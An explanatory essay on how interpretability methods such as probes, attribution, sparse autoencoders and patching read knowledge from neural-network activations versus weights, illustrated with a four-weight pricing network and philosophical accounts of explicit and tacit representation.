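# Reading tacit knowledge in neural networks: weights compared with activations

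## Weights, activations and the methods that read them

An artificial neural network is a program that turns numbers into other numbers by multiplying, adding and applying a few simple fixed functions. Image classifiers, game-playing systems and language models such as ChatGPT are all neural networks. Training sets a network's weights, also called parameters, which are the numbers that determine how it transforms any input. Activations are the numbers the network computes while processing a particular input, so they change from one input to the next while the weights stay the same.

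Interpretability research tries to find out what a trained network has learned, and most of its tools analyze activations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the weights as implementing an algorithm and the activations as what the algorithm transforms. The paper adds that the field has paid little attention to how the weights produce the structure that researchers find in activations.

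This imbalance may matter because some of what a network knows may exist only in the way its weights turn one pattern of activity into the next, without any pattern that represents it. Budding (2025) points out in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that a neural network's weights determine how it processes an input, whereas older expert systems looked up rules in a database. Philosophers call knowledge tacit when it guides behaviour in this way without being explicitly stated inside the system. It is still unclear whether tools built for activations can recover tacit knowledge at all, and how much more one learns by analysing the weights.

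### A network with four weights

A very small case makes the difference concrete. Suppose a wholesaler adds 20 per cent to the cost of an order, but only 10 per cent to whatever part of the cost lies above 100. If x is the cost and y the price, then

y = 1.2x − 0.1·max(0, x − 100).

A network can compute this with a single hidden unit, an intermediate number between input and output. The hidden unit computes h = max(0, x − 100), and the output is y = 1.2x − 0.1h. The function max(0, ·), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, is called ReLU and is standard in neural networks. The network has four weights: the 1 that multiplies x entering the hidden unit, the −100 added there (a bias, which also counts as a weight), the 1.2 on the direct connection from input to output, and the −0.1 on the connection from the hidden unit to the output.

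A forward pass is one run of the calculation from input to output. For x = 50, the hidden unit receives −50 and gives 0, and the price is 60. For x = 150, the unit gives 50, and the price is 180 − 5 = 175. Counting the input and the output, the activations are 50, 0 and 60 on the first pass and 150, 50 and 175 on the second. The 20 per cent rate affected both prices but is not one of the activations.

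### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. A table of weights called the embedding first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The list has hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) called this running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, and the name is still used. The stream does no processing itself. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. What a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. After the last layer,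 a final table of weights, the unembedding, converts the vector into a score for each possible next token.

The layers come in pairs, an attention layer and then a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the effect of the pair numbered ℓ as

h′ = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1)),  h(ℓ) = h′ + MLP(h′),

where h(ℓ) is the residual stream after that pair.

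Attention layers move information between tokens. Each layer has several heads that work in parallel, and each head selects which earlier tokens to draw on and copies information from them. Elhage and colleagues showed that these two functions are separate. A head's attention pattern, the table of how strongly each token draws on each other token, is softmax(xᵀ·W_Qᵀ·W_K·x), where x now stands for the vectors in the stream, W_Q and W_K are weight matrices, and softmax converts scores into positive shares that add up to one. A different product of weight matrices, W_O·W_V, determines what the head copies. These matrices are weights in the sense that matters for tacit knowledge, but the entries of the attention pattern, which researchers often call "attention weights", are activations, because the network computes them afresh for every input.

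An MLP works on each token's vector separately. It computes W₂·σ(W₁·h + b₁) + b₂, where h is the token's vector, σ is a function such as ReLU, and W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are weights. The outputs of σ are the activations of the MLP's neurons, and a typical MLP has about four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. The price network has nearly the same form, with W₁ = 1, b₁ = −100 and W₂ = −0.1. Its 1.2x term bypasses the hidden unit, much as the residual stream bypasses each layer. According to Barez and colleagues, attention mostly routes and combines information across tokens, while MLPs often transform it and supply stored facts. This rough distinction explains why so many attempts to find or edit a model's factual knowledge focus on the MLPs.

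### The reading methods

Five methods appear repeatedly in the evidence. They take different inputs, and much of what each can find depends on its input.

A probe is a small model, trained on labelled examples, that predicts some property of the input from a network's activations. To test whether a language model's activations encode a noun's grammatical number, for example, a researcher runs many sentences through the model, collects the activations at some layer, labels each sentence singular or plural, and fits the probe. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each activation by a number, add the results and a constant, and use the sum to make the prediction. If the probe does well on sentences that were not used to fit it, the property can be decoded from that layer, although the network may not use it.

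Attribution measures how much each part of the input, or each internal component, contributed to the output or to a later component in a single forward pass. Many versions use the gradient, which is the rate at which the output would change if that part changed slightly. The gradient depends on the weights as well as the activations, so these versions provide some information about the weights that a probe does not.

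A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. It needs no labels, only activations from one place in the network being studied, usually a great many of them. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the amount of dictionary activity. Researchers then look at the inputs on which a direction is active and try to work out what it represents.

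A transcoder learns to predict a layer's output from its input, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations at a single point. The layer is usually an MLP. Only a few of the transcoder's features are active at a time, which makes it a sparser, simpler substitute for the layer.

In activation patching, the experimenter runs the network on one input, replaces an activation with its value from a forward pass on another input, lets the rest of the computation run, and records how the output changes. A large change shows that the patched component helps cause the difference in output between the two inputs. Some experimenters replace the activation with zero or an average value instead.

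All of these depend on running the network on chosen inputs. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) gives a language model only another network's weights, written out as text, and compares this task to reading a program rather than watching a computation. The comparison fits the price network well.

### Reading the price network

If a probe is trained to find the 20 per cent rate, the label is 0.2 for x = 50, x = 150 and every other order, because the rate is a fact about the network and not about any order. The probe has nothing to learn from the activations, since it can get every label right by setting its constant to 0.2 and ignoring them. It would score just as well on activations from an unrelated network.

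Changing the label to the rate on the *last* unit of cost, which is 0.2 below 100 and 0.1 above, makes the label vary, and a probe can then predict it by checking whether h is above zero. But the probe detects only whether the order exceeds 100, and the figures 0.2 and 0.1 came from the person who wrote the labels. A sparse autoencoder trained on the hidden unit wouldn't recover the rates either, since it could at most yield a feature for the amount by which an order exceeds 100.

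The gradient does better. It is 1.2 at x = 50 and 1.1 at x = 150, and each value reflects something about the weights that no activation holds, but only about the weights that affect the output near that input. At x = 50 the hidden unit gives zero, and it still gives zero if x changes slightly, so the −0.1 has no effect on the gradient and attribution misses the lower rate completely. Extrapolating from that gradient gives a price of 180 at x = 150, which is 5 too high. Sharkey and colleagues note more generally that gradient methods give a first-order approximation, a straight line through one point, which is sometimes poor.

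The result of patching also depends on the choice of inputs. If we take the pass on x = 150 and replace h = 50 with the zero from the pass on x = 50, the price rises from 175 to 180, so the hidden unit was reducing the price by 5, or 0.1 for each unit of cost above 100. If we patch h between x = 50 and x = 80, the price doesn't change, because h is zero in both passes. Similarly, a transcoder fitted to the hidden unit's contribution would learn that it is always zero if all the training orders had costs below 100. A transcoder trained on the whole range could capture the reduction, but the rule would then be in the transcoder's own weights, which someone would still have to read.

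We can read both rules from the weights without giving the network any input. The direct connection has a weight of 1.2, which is the slope below 100. The bias places the change in slope at 100, and above that point the slope is 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1.

The example makes weight analysis look better than it is, for two reasons. First, the lower rate depends on several weights together, and a reader has to work out how they combine. Changing the 1, −100 and −0.1 to 2, −200 and −0.05 doubles the hidden activation but leaves every price the same, because the weights' combined effect is unchanged. Second, a reader cannot tell from the weights that x is a cost and y a price, so "20 per cent markup" is partly our description.

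Without opening the network, someone could still find both slopes by plotting enough orders against their prices, provided the orders fall on both sides of 100. But the plot would show only that the prices fit the rules. A long table of stored prices would produce the same plot, even though it contains no rate to find or change.

### From four weights to billions

The price network example may also apply to large networks. Barez and colleagues remark that operations such as "add 3" describe arithmetic and geometric tasks more naturally than a list of features in the activations does, and a markup is such an operation. But a language model can do things that the price network cannot. When asked what the markup is, it may compute an activation that encodes "20 per cent" and answer from it. We therefore can't settle by reflection alone whether a particular piece of a model's knowledge is tacit,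 because that depends on what the model does with the content, and on which inputs.

Being able to read four weights does not mean we can read the weights of a large model. In the simplest transformer, which has no layers between embedding and unembedding, the product of those two matrices is a table of which token tends to follow which. Elhage and colleagues give the example of "Obama" following "Barack". They could extend this kind of reading to models with one or two attention layers, but reported much less success with MLPs. More recent work uses whole sets of trained weights as data from which another model can learn. *Weight Oracles* (2026), which tries to have a language model describe a network from its weights, states that the supporting findings come from populations of small models and that it is unverified whether the structure is as recoverable in a large language model.

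A network's output shows neither tacit knowledge nor *unexpressed* knowledge, so the two are easy to confuse. Unexpressed knowledge is content coded in the activations but missing from the output. Suppose the price network has another hidden unit, k = max(0, x − 120), with an output weight of zero. For x = 150 it computes 30. A probe would find that number in the activations, but the price does not depend on it. Unexpressed knowledge can arise in large models too. Barez and colleagues note that activations can carry information that later layers never use, such as leftovers from earlier processing. Another case would be a language model whose activations coded the right answer while it printed a wrong one.

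The 20 per cent rate is the opposite case, because it affects every price the network produces but no activation encodes it. A probe that finds information missing from a model's output has therefore found unexpressed knowledge, which is not evidence that probes can detect tacit knowledge.

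## How explicit and tacit representation are distinguished

Philosophers distinguished explicit from tacit knowledge when most artificial intelligence still consisted of rules that programmers wrote by hand. They wanted to know how much of what a program or a person knows must be stored internally as statements. Neural network researchers have adopted the distinction, along with an old disagreement about whether a system represents its tacit knowledge.

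### Three styles of representation

Daniel Dennett, a philosopher of mind, distinguished explicit, implicit and tacit representation in *Styles of Mental Representation* (1983). A system represents something explicitly if it contains a physical structure that codes for that thing, the structure is in a place where it can affect what the system does, and the system has some way to read it. Lewis Smith's essay *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) applies Dennett's ideas to language models. It gives a spreadsheet cell, a logical formula and a function definition in a programming language as typical examples of explicit representation.

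Dennett called content implicit if a system's explicit content entails it. A database that lists Lyon as a city in France and France as a country in Europe implicitly represents Lyon as a city in Europe. It does so even if the program that searches it can't combine the two entries, because entailment depends only on the contents. The implicit content is also *potentially* explicit if the program can combine the entries when a user asks.

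Tacit representation is know-how built into the way a system works. A pocket calculator can add correctly without storing a list of sums or the rule for carrying digits, because its circuits turn any pair of numbers into their total. Its knowledge of addition isn't implicit in Dennett's sense, because no stored statement entails the total.

The distinction between explicit and tacit representation does not depend on awareness. Psychologists often call knowledge explicit only if a person can report it, but Steiner (2005), in *Mental Explicitness*, warns against confusing this with the explicit coding of a content. A person can respond to a word or image without being conscious of it, and Steiner thinks the brain probably still codes that content explicitly.

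### The regress argument

Dennett supported tacit representation with a regress argument. His target was the view, often put as "no computation without representation", that a system can use a piece of knowledge only through an explicit representation of it. Smith retells the argument with a chess player, human or machine, who has to decide where a knight can go. Spelled out, it has five steps:

1. Suppose the player can use the rule for knights only by consulting an internal statement of it.
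2. A statement doesn't move a piece. Some process has to find it, interpret it and apply it to the present position.
3. That process also involves knowledge, namely how to interpret the statement and what following it consists in.
4. If the player can use this further knowledge only by consulting another statement, another process has to interpret and apply that one, which requires yet more knowledge, and so on without end.
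5. But players do move, after a finite number of steps. So some process must apply a rule without consulting a statement of how to apply it.

Any knowledge in that last process is tacit. Steiner connects the argument with Lewis Carroll's story of Achilles and the tortoise, in which the tortoise insists on writing down every rule of inference as another premise and so never has to accept the conclusion. He also notes that Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, two of the best-known defenders of explicit representation, accept that rule-following ends in hardwired processes. So there is little dispute that tacit knowledge exists.

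The argument doesn't show that any particular rule is tacit, so it leaves open how much tacit knowledge there is. A chess program could store the rule for knights as a statement and use a small general-purpose interpreter to apply it, in which case only the interpreter's know-how would be tacit. Similarly, when a prompt explains the rules of an invented game, a language model may sometimes encode those rules explicitly in its activations, while its general skill at following instructions remains in the weights. Smith claims only that a network doesn't need an explicit rule for knights. It might represent the board explicitly and get the moves right through a collection of circuits and heuristics, none of which explicitly represents the rule.

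### The program that wanted its queen out

In Dennett's best-known example, also from chess, the designer of one program criticised a rival program by saying that it "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful because an opponent who believed it could expect to chase the queen around the board. Yet Dennett observed that none of the rival program's many levels of explicit representation contained anything with that content.

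In *Inexplicit Information*, Cummins (1986) asks what could make the designer's description true. He first rules out an answer he finds uninteresting, in which the code instructs the program to bring out whichever piece it currently rates highest, and early in the game that piece is usually the queen. The running program would then construct the explicit goal of deploying the queen, although no programmer had written it. So knowledge isn't tacit just because it isn't stated in a program's code or a network's weights, since the system may construct the statement as it runs.

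If the running program never constructs such a goal, the tendency could have several sources, including the order in which the program considers its pieces. Suppose it starts with its lowest-rated pieces and turns to the queen only when it has found no acceptable move with any other. Suppose also that its scoring routine rewards aggressive moves, because the programmer had the middle game in mind. Few opening moves are aggressive, so moves with the other pieces score badly and the program reaches the queen much too soon. Cummins compares this with a fault-finding program that tests the capacitors only after it has verified the power supply. When it is testing capacitors, its position in the procedure carries the information that the power supply works, so its memory doesn't need an entry recording this.

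The tendency to bring the queen out early might also depend on the opponents. A program with weak tactics for controlling the centre will lose its knights against good players unless it brings out its queen to protect them. Cummins compares this case to directions to his house that mention only left turns, right turns and numbers of houses. Anyone who follows them from the right starting point will arrive, but nobody could work out the address from them without a map or walking the route. If the program brings its queen out early for this reason, he thinks it is misleading to say that it has any view about queens.

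Finally, the program might contain the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen" and simply execute it. Cummins denies that the program would then believe it should deploy its queen. It represents the positions of the pieces, since it can reason from them and revise them, but it can't use the instruction as a premise or weigh evidence against it. He adds that a rubber band executes the rule "if pulled, then stretch" in the same sense. He still grants that the system contains the information, in whatever physical structure makes it carry out the instruction.

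On Cummins's analysis, a description such as "wants its queen out early" may sum up a pattern that has no single source in the weights. If the pattern depends on the opponents, even a complete reading of the weights would miss part of the explanation. His analysis also implies that storing a network's weights as numbers in a computer's memory does not make them explicit for the network. Cummins points out that a program file is data for the interpreter that runs it, not for the resulting chess system. Likewise, the hardware reads the weight 1.2 in the price network, but no part of the network receives "the rate is 1.2" as an input.

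### Explicitness as a matter of cost

Dennett's definition requires a structure and a means of reading it, but it doesn't specify how much work the reading may involve. Kirsh (1990) made this the central question of *When is Information Explicitly Represented?* On his account, information is explicit to the extent that a system can extract and use it quickly. In the ideal case, retrieval takes constant time, so the work does not grow with the size of the problem.

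In one of his illustrations, "5", "fifth root of 3,125" and "seventeenth root of 762,939,453,125" all refer to the same number. A reader recognises the number at once from the numeral, but has to do some arithmetic for the fifth root and much more for the seventeenth. Explicitness therefore comes in degrees. It also depends on the reader, since someone who had memorised the powers of five could retrieve all three answers at about the same speed.

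The price network shows why the physical presence of information is not enough to make it explicit. The input, the cost of an order, already determines how far the cost exceeds 100, but the output can use that amount directly only once the hidden unit has computed it. The information is therefore more explicit at the hidden unit than in the input.

In larger networks the next layer usually begins by taking weighted sums of the activations, so it needs little further computation to use content that a weighted sum can extract. This is a reason to prefer linear probes when testing for explicit representation. A more powerful probe might succeed only because it does computation that the network never does.

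Garg, Kleinberg and Peng formalize a related distinction in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026). They call a set of features linearly *represented* if the activations are a sum of directions, one for each active feature, and linearly *accessible* if a linear reader can recover the features from that sum. Suppose a layer must hold m possible features, with at most k active on any input. If any decoding procedure is allowed, on the order of k·log(m/k) neurons are enough. For a linear reader, they prove that the layer needs at least on the order of (k²/log k)·log(m/k) neurons, and that on the order of k²·log m are enough. When many more features are possible than active, doubling k roughly doubles the number of neurons needed for unrestricted decoding and nearly quadruples the number needed for linear decoding. A layer can therefore contain all the information but have too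 few neurons for a linear reader to recover it. On Kirsh's measure, such content is present but less explicit.

This scale measures how much computation a system needs to turn stored information into usable content, so it does not cover the price network's tacit knowledge of its rate. No computation in the network, however long, takes its weight of 1.2 and makes that rate available to a later step. In one respect, tacit knowledge can still be treated as the far end of the scale, because knowledge that a system can never state is hard to separate sharply from knowledge that it needs a long computation to state.

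A measure of how easily information can be extracted also leaves out whether the network uses it. A probe could read the number held in the price network's spare hidden unit k in one step, but the output did not depend on it. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, define representations as internal components whose function is to encode information about something external and so to drive appropriate behaviour. By that definition, easy extraction is evidence of explicit representation but does not establish it.

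### Activations, weights and beliefs

Gerard O'Brien and Jonathan Opie applied Dennett's categories to neural networks in *A Connectionist Theory of Phenomenal Experience* (1999), classing activation patterns as explicit and connection weights as tacit. A stable activation pattern is a distinct physical state to which the rest of the system can respond, whereas the weights determine which pattern each input produces. O'Brien and Opie proposed that conscious experience consists of explicit representation in the brain, but one can accept their mapping without accepting that theory.

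Weights are poor candidates for explicit representation partly because each one helps store many things. Steiner calls this superpositional storage, and notes that a single structure of connections can hold different pieces of knowledge while the system is using none of them. He also shows how easily weights could count as explicit under a loose definition. The psychologists Zoltán Dienes and Josef Perner count a content as explicit if some internal state has the function of indicating it, and someone could claim that weights have the function of indicating relations in the world. Dennett's requirement that a mechanism read the state excludes weights, as long as that mechanism has to be part of the network.

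O'Brien and Opie also inferred that the distinction between potentially explicit and tacit information disappears in networks, because a network's weights serve as both its memory and its way of processing, while a conventional computer keeps its retrievable data apart from its built-in operations. The distinction does disappear with respect to storage, since the weights hold both kinds of information. But it remains for a researcher who studies activations, who can find potentially explicit content by choosing the right input but can't find content that stays tacit with any input.

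David Chalmers's *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) faces a similar difficulty. He wants interpretability to describe AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, such as believing or wanting something to be the case, and ideally to keep a running log of them. He divides these attitudes into occurrent and dispositional. Someone asleep still has the dispositional belief that Paris is the capital of France, which is usually inactive but available. Someone who is just now judging that France has won more medals than Australia has an occurrent attitude. Chalmers suggests that in a neural network, activations would encode the occurrent attitudes and weights the dispositional ones.

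This resembles O'Brien and Opie's mapping, but a dispositional belief can by definition become active, so it is closer to potentially explicit knowledge than to tacit knowledge. A rule that guides a network's processing but never becomes active itself would not fit well into either of Chalmers's categories.

The dispositional category also has no natural limit. Chalmers acknowledges that a system that believes p arguably has a dispositional belief in "p or q" for every q, which would make a complete log infinite. He considers restricting the log to occurrent attitudes or to the most significant ones. Kirsh's measure points to a different problem, which is that the category ignores the work needed to activate a belief. Two networks might both answer yes to "p or q", one by looking up p and applying a general circuit for "or", and the other by retrieving a separate stored answer to the whole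 question. Editing p out of the weights would change the first network's answer but not the second's, although Chalmers's scheme would assign the same belief to both.

### The strong feature hypothesis

Much interpretability research has searched activations for directions that stand for recognisable things, such as a colour or the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers call these things features, but *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* notes that they use the word both for a property of the input and for whatever inside the network detects it. To avoid this confusion, Smith, writing as a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, calls a direction in activation space an "atom" and keeps "feature" for what it may stand for.

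He distinguishes two versions of the linear representation hypothesis. In the weak version, atoms represent some or many of the features a network uses, while in the strong version they represent all or nearly all of them. A separate assumption, monosemanticity, is that each atom has a single meaning a person can understand in isolation. The strong version and monosemanticity together make up the strong feature hypothesis, according to which everything a network knows has its own direction. If that were true, a long enough catalogue of features would describe the network completely, and a safety researcher could in principle check a model by searching the catalogue for dangerous entries.

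Smith considers the weak version well supported but doubts that its success is much evidence for the strong one. Finding many features along directions doesn't show that a network has nothing else, and enlarging a sparse autoencoder's dictionary doesn't resolve the question. Suppose a model represents coloured shapes with three atoms for colour and three for shape. A larger dictionary may learn nine entries, one for each combination, which hides the fact that the model represents colour and shape separately. Even a genuine atom may have no meaning outside the computation. For example, a counter that records how often an internal procedure has run would be a clear variable in the program but would correspond to nothing in the input or output.

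The knight example is part of a more basic objection, that some knowledge may have no atom at all. At the time, Anthropic's researchers had trained a sparse autoencoder with 34 million directions and speculated that orders of magnitude more features remained to be found. Smith thinks such estimates were motivated partly by models' ability to recite facts for which nobody had found a feature. He replies that this ability shows there are missing features only if a model can't know a fact without devoting a direction to it. The estimates therefore already relied on the strong hypothesis. Potentially explicit knowledge offers a less dramatic explanation, since a researcher could also miss a feature because the sampled texts never activated it.

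His other chess example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself and combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. When it prefers move A to move B, sometimes the network's evaluation of the positions already favours A, and a researcher could read this from the network. But if the preference comes from a search 200 moves deep, in which the positions that follow A turn out better on average, the reasons may not be represented anywhere short of the whole system. Smith grants that some variable presumably records the choice of A, but that variable doesn't represent the reasons for it.

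This shows that a system can act on reasons it never states. It is weaker evidence about weights than the knight example, because AlphaZero's search is ordinary code that runs the network many times and keeps explicit scores for the moves. The search lacks only a summary of why the scores came out as they did. Smith says he would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights, and offers the case as an especially clear example of tacit computation.

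In a later review of the essay, he wrote that he had been too cautious and that the title should have said the hypothesis *is* wrong. He now thought the regress probably always refuted versions that include monosemanticity. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, we still have to explain how the feature understands the concept. He found it more defensible to say that atoms are the network's main internal format while leaving open what they mean, though he remained sceptical of that too. He added that the strong hypothesis had become much less widespread, and that researchers now valued sparse autoencoders more as exploratory tools than as a way to discover a network's true variables.

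A reader of the essay asked whether one could build a toy model that represents something tacitly but not explicitly. The price network is a modest example, but its 20 per cent rate is tacit only because the network was too small to represent it explicitly. A more informative toy model would be a *trained* network that had enough room to represent a rule explicitly but followed the rule without doing so.

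Another reader asked what experiment could show whether the strong hypothesis is false, or true but with features people can't interpret. Smith suggested looking for a structure that clearly does some job in an algorithm but can't easily be described in terms of directions. Finding one would count against the hypothesis, but would not by itself show that anything was tacit. For example, a network might represent the days of the week as points on a circle. A circle needs two dimensions, so it doesn't fit a hypothesis about single directions, but the representation is still explicit.

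### The case for explicit features

The evidence for directions is older than language models. Garg and colleagues trace it to word embeddings in 2013. They also cite Alain and Bengio's 2016 finding that linear probes could extract features, such as the presence of a cat or dog, more easily from deeper layers of vision models. Some directions also affect behaviour. Williams and colleagues describe an experiment in which Marks and Tegmark (2023) shifted activations along directions their probes had found. This caused language models to treat false statements as true and true ones as false.

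Garg and colleagues prove an upper bound under which, for fixed k, the number of linearly accessible features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Lack of room is therefore not a serious objection to a very large catalogue of such features. However, the bound gives no reason to think that a trained network stores all its knowledge in that form.

Defenders of explicit features can also accept the regress but deny that it applies to their view. They can hold that directions carry everything a network represents, and that the weights are the machinery that takes it from one representation to the next. The knight's moves would then be a fact about the machinery, and the network would no more represent them than a calculator represents the laws of electricity. This seems to me the best reply available, but it gives up the claim that a catalogue of features would be complete. The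 catalogue would leave out the weights, which a researcher would still have to study to predict the network's moves.

### Ramsey's objection

William Ramsey defends a similar restriction on the word "representation" in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007). He holds that anyone who explains behaviour by internal representations must say how the proposed structures function as representations and not merely as causes. In his view, tacit states fail this test. Saying that a network's weights tacitly represent a rule means only that the network is built to behave in accordance with the rule, and by that standard a lock would represent the shape of its key.

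Advocates of explicit features can't simply adopt this argument, because Ramsey is nearly as strict about activations. He also denies that an internal state represents something merely because it responds to it reliably, and he concludes that many connectionist models contain no representations in any useful sense. By his standard, a researcher would have to show that the network uses a direction as a stand-in for what the direction is supposed to represent. Interventions like Marks and Tegmark's provide some of this evidence, but a successful probe alone does not.

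Part of the disagreement is about words. One can speak of tacit knowledge and reserve "representation" for explicit states, and Smith says that nothing in his main argument depends on this choice. But whichever term is used, Ramsey's challenge still raises the question of what gives a tacit state one content rather than another. Suppose a network always produces a verb that agrees with its subject, and in all its training sentences the subject is also the first noun. The rules "agree with the subject" and "agree with the first noun" fit this behaviour equally well. If the weights contain knowledge of only one of these rules, something about the mechanism must determine which one.

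Martin Davies's causal account, which researchers can test by editing weights, requires a single mechanism behind all the transitions that fit a rule. Smith is more permissive. He says animals tacitly pursue the goal of maximising their genetic fitness, through many separate behaviours that together serve it. Under Davies's requirement, this would not be one piece of tacit knowledge. The stricter standard seems better for reading weights because it gives the researcher something definite to find, but it may exclude some of the goals that Smith most wants interpretability researchers to consider.

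### Explicit now, potentially explicit, and tacit on every input

The most useful distinction for studying networks is based on when, if ever, a content appears in the activations. When a language model that can name the capital of France is continuing a recipe for onion soup, probably none of its activations code that Paris is the capital, although the weights that would produce the answer are unchanged. The knowledge is then potentially explicit. When the prompt is "The capital of France is", the activations at some layer may code "Paris" in a form that later layers can use, which would make the content explicit at that moment.

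An activation that codes "Paris" doesn't necessarily code the whole fact that Paris is the capital of France. An MLP could respond to the combination of "capital" and "France" by adding a direction for "Paris" to the residual stream. The answer would then be explicit in the activations, while the relation that produced it would remain tacit in the weights. Whether the full proposition ever appears in the activations depends on the model and perhaps on the question.

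A rule of grammar is a better candidate for knowledge that is tacit on every input. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb agrees with "keys", not the nearer noun "cabinet". A model that gets this right may well have one activation for the plural subject and another that favours plural verbs, but neither codes the rule that verbs agree with their subjects. A small model might be trained only on children's stories that never contain the words "subject" or "verb", and be unable to discuss grammar. If its weights always produce plural verbs for plural subjects, and no input produces an activation that codes the rule, its knowledge of the rule is tacit on every input.

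A large model is harder to classify because it can state the rule when asked. It was trained on grammar books, and its activations may code the rule explicitly while it answers. That makes the grammar-book statement potentially explicit, but the model may choose its verbs by an unrelated mechanism, much as most people speak grammatically without consulting what they learned at school. A researcher could test for a connection by altering the activations that code the stated rule and checking whether the model's verbs change in ordinary sentences.

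What an activation codes also depends on how the network uses it. If the price network receives an order that costs 1, its output is 1.2, the same number as the weight that sets the markup. That output still codes only the price of that order. It would code the markup rate if a later part of the network used it to price other orders.

A single input can show that a content is potentially explicit. To show that it is tacit on every input, a researcher would have to rule out every untried input, which no finite set of activations can do. A probe may also fail because it was too weak or because nobody tried the right prompt. The weights determine what happens on every input, so in principle they could show whether the content is always tacit, if someone can work out what they do.

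## What each method can recover in principle

Some limits of these methods are mathematical and apply to any network. They are strictest for probes, which have to predict a label from the activations at one place in the network.

### Information about a label

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, treat probing as an estimate of mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If T is the label and R the activations, then

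I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

H(T), the entropy of the label, is the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the activations, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Entropy is one bit for a label that takes two values equally often and zero for a label that never changes. Since H(T | R) can't be negative, I(T; R) can't exceed H(T), so it is zero for a constant label, whatever the activations contain and however good the probe is. No probe could therefore find the price network's 20 per cent rate, or any other rule that a network follows on every input.

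A researcher can avoid this problem by varying the network instead. Given activations from many price networks with different rates, a probe could recover each rate by dividing the price by the cost, at least for small orders. But it would need both numbers, so it would be reading how the network turns one activation into another.

Labels that do vary face a different limit. Once training has fixed the weights, the activations are a function of the input. The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, states that a function of some data can't carry more information about a label than the data did. If S is the input text, then

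I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S).

This holds even when the model supplies a fact that isn't in the prompt. The prompt "The capital of France is" doesn't contain the word "Paris", though the activations may well encode it. Mutual information measures only how far one variable narrows down another. If the prompt names one of four countries with equal probability, the label "capital of the named country" has an entropy of two bits, and the country's name already determines it. The link between France and Paris is the same on every prompt, so it adds nothing to the mutual information, even though it is what the network contributes.

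Activations often carry all the information in the input text. Pimentel and colleagues assumed that BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, never gives two sentences the same activations, so the activations identify the sentence and carry all its information. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves something similar for transformers that generate text. If the initial weights are random and training takes a finite number of ordinary gradient steps, then with probability one any two different prompts produce different activations at the last token. The proof requires smooth activation functions, so it doesn't cover ReLU, and rounding the weights to low precision can also break the guarantee. The team made billions of comparisons in six language models and found no two prompts with the same activations. Their algorithm,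 SipIt, recovers a prompt exactly from one layer's activations. It tries tokens in the first position until one reproduces the activations observed there, then moves to the next position.

An unlimited probe could find any property of the prompt in the activations, such as whether the prompt has a prime number of letters. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that we would learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the activations.

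Measurements by Pimentel and colleagues show that real probes are far from perfect. The researchers used probes to estimate how much information about parts of speech BERT and fastText carry in eleven languages. FastText is a table that gives a word the same vector in every sentence. BERT's activations should carry at least as much information, because they also reveal which word is present, but the estimate was higher for BERT in only five of the languages. In Turkish, the probe left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about the part of speech with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. Pimentel and colleagues attributed such results to the difficulty of learning the right function from limited data, and suggested that researchers study how easily a probe can extract information instead of how much there is.

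### When the probe does the work

Suppose a network receives two binary inputs, a and b, and the label is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. No weighted sum of a and b separates the two labels, so a linear probe on the inputs can't classify all four combinations correctly. Now suppose the next layer keeps a and b and adds a hidden unit, h = max(0, a + b − 1), which is 1 only when both inputs are 1. The label equals a + b − 2h, so a linear probe on this layer can classify every combination correctly. But a probe with its own hidden unit could do the same from the raw inputs by computing h itself, so its success wouldn't be evidence that the network computes h.

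Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check on how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself learning the task. For part-of-speech tagging, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags and used the same tag for that word in every sentence. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

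On the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on real tags and 71.2 per cent on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of only 4.5. The hidden layer barely improved accuracy on real tags but made the probe much better at memorising random ones. Cutting it from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced accuracy. Linear probes were slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first, but more selective, perhaps because a word's identity is easier to read from the first layer.

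*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the method to probes that predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One of the controls therefore shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 of the main probes did better than their controls.

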